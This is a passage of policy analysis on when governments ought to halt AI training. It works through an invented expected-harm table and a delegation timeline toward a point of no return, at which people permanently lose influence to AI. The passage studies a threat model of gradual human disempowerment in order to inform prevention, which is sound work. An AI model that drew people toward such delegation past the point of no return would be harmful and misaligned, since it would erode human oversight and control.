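As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that people will permanently lose their influence unless governments halt training. That loss would be 100 units of harm, and a halt would cause 10. If governments wait, they halt only if a clear warning comes in time. The table gives the expected harm, including the harm from any halt.

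| Policy | If a halt prevents all of the loss | If a halt prevents half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, with a 90% chance of a timely warning | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance | 11 | 16 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Never halt | 20 | 20 |

If a halt works perfectly, halting now is better than waiting unless the chance of a timely warning is above about 56%. If existing models can still cause half of the loss, halting now is no better than never halting, and waiting is better than both. The possibility of an unseen point of no return therefore supports an early halt only if the halt would be reasonably effective.

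A warning also has to come early enough for governments to act on it. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that development would continue after society decided to stop, while governments were still trying to slow it. The post adds that pausing now would make a later pause more likely. Bostrom suggests the opposite, that people might conclude an early pause had been pointless and refuse another. Both are plausible, and the outcome would probably depend on whether the first pause had produced anything useful.

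A training halt may have to begin long before the point of no return. In the worked example, if that point comes when AI makes half of all decisions, society reaches it after 6.9 years with no policy. But models become able to make half of all decisions after only 15 months, when organisations have delegated just 16%. If a training halt began any later, the models already in use would be capable enough for delegation to eventually pass the point of no return. Governments would then need a lasting limit on delegation, or a comprehensive halt that withdrew some of the models.

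The deadline for beginning a training halt depends on how much existing AI can do. If models could make only 15% of decisions at the start, instead of 40%, governments would have more than four years to begin one. If models could already make more than half, the deadline would have passed before anyone had clear evidence of a loss.
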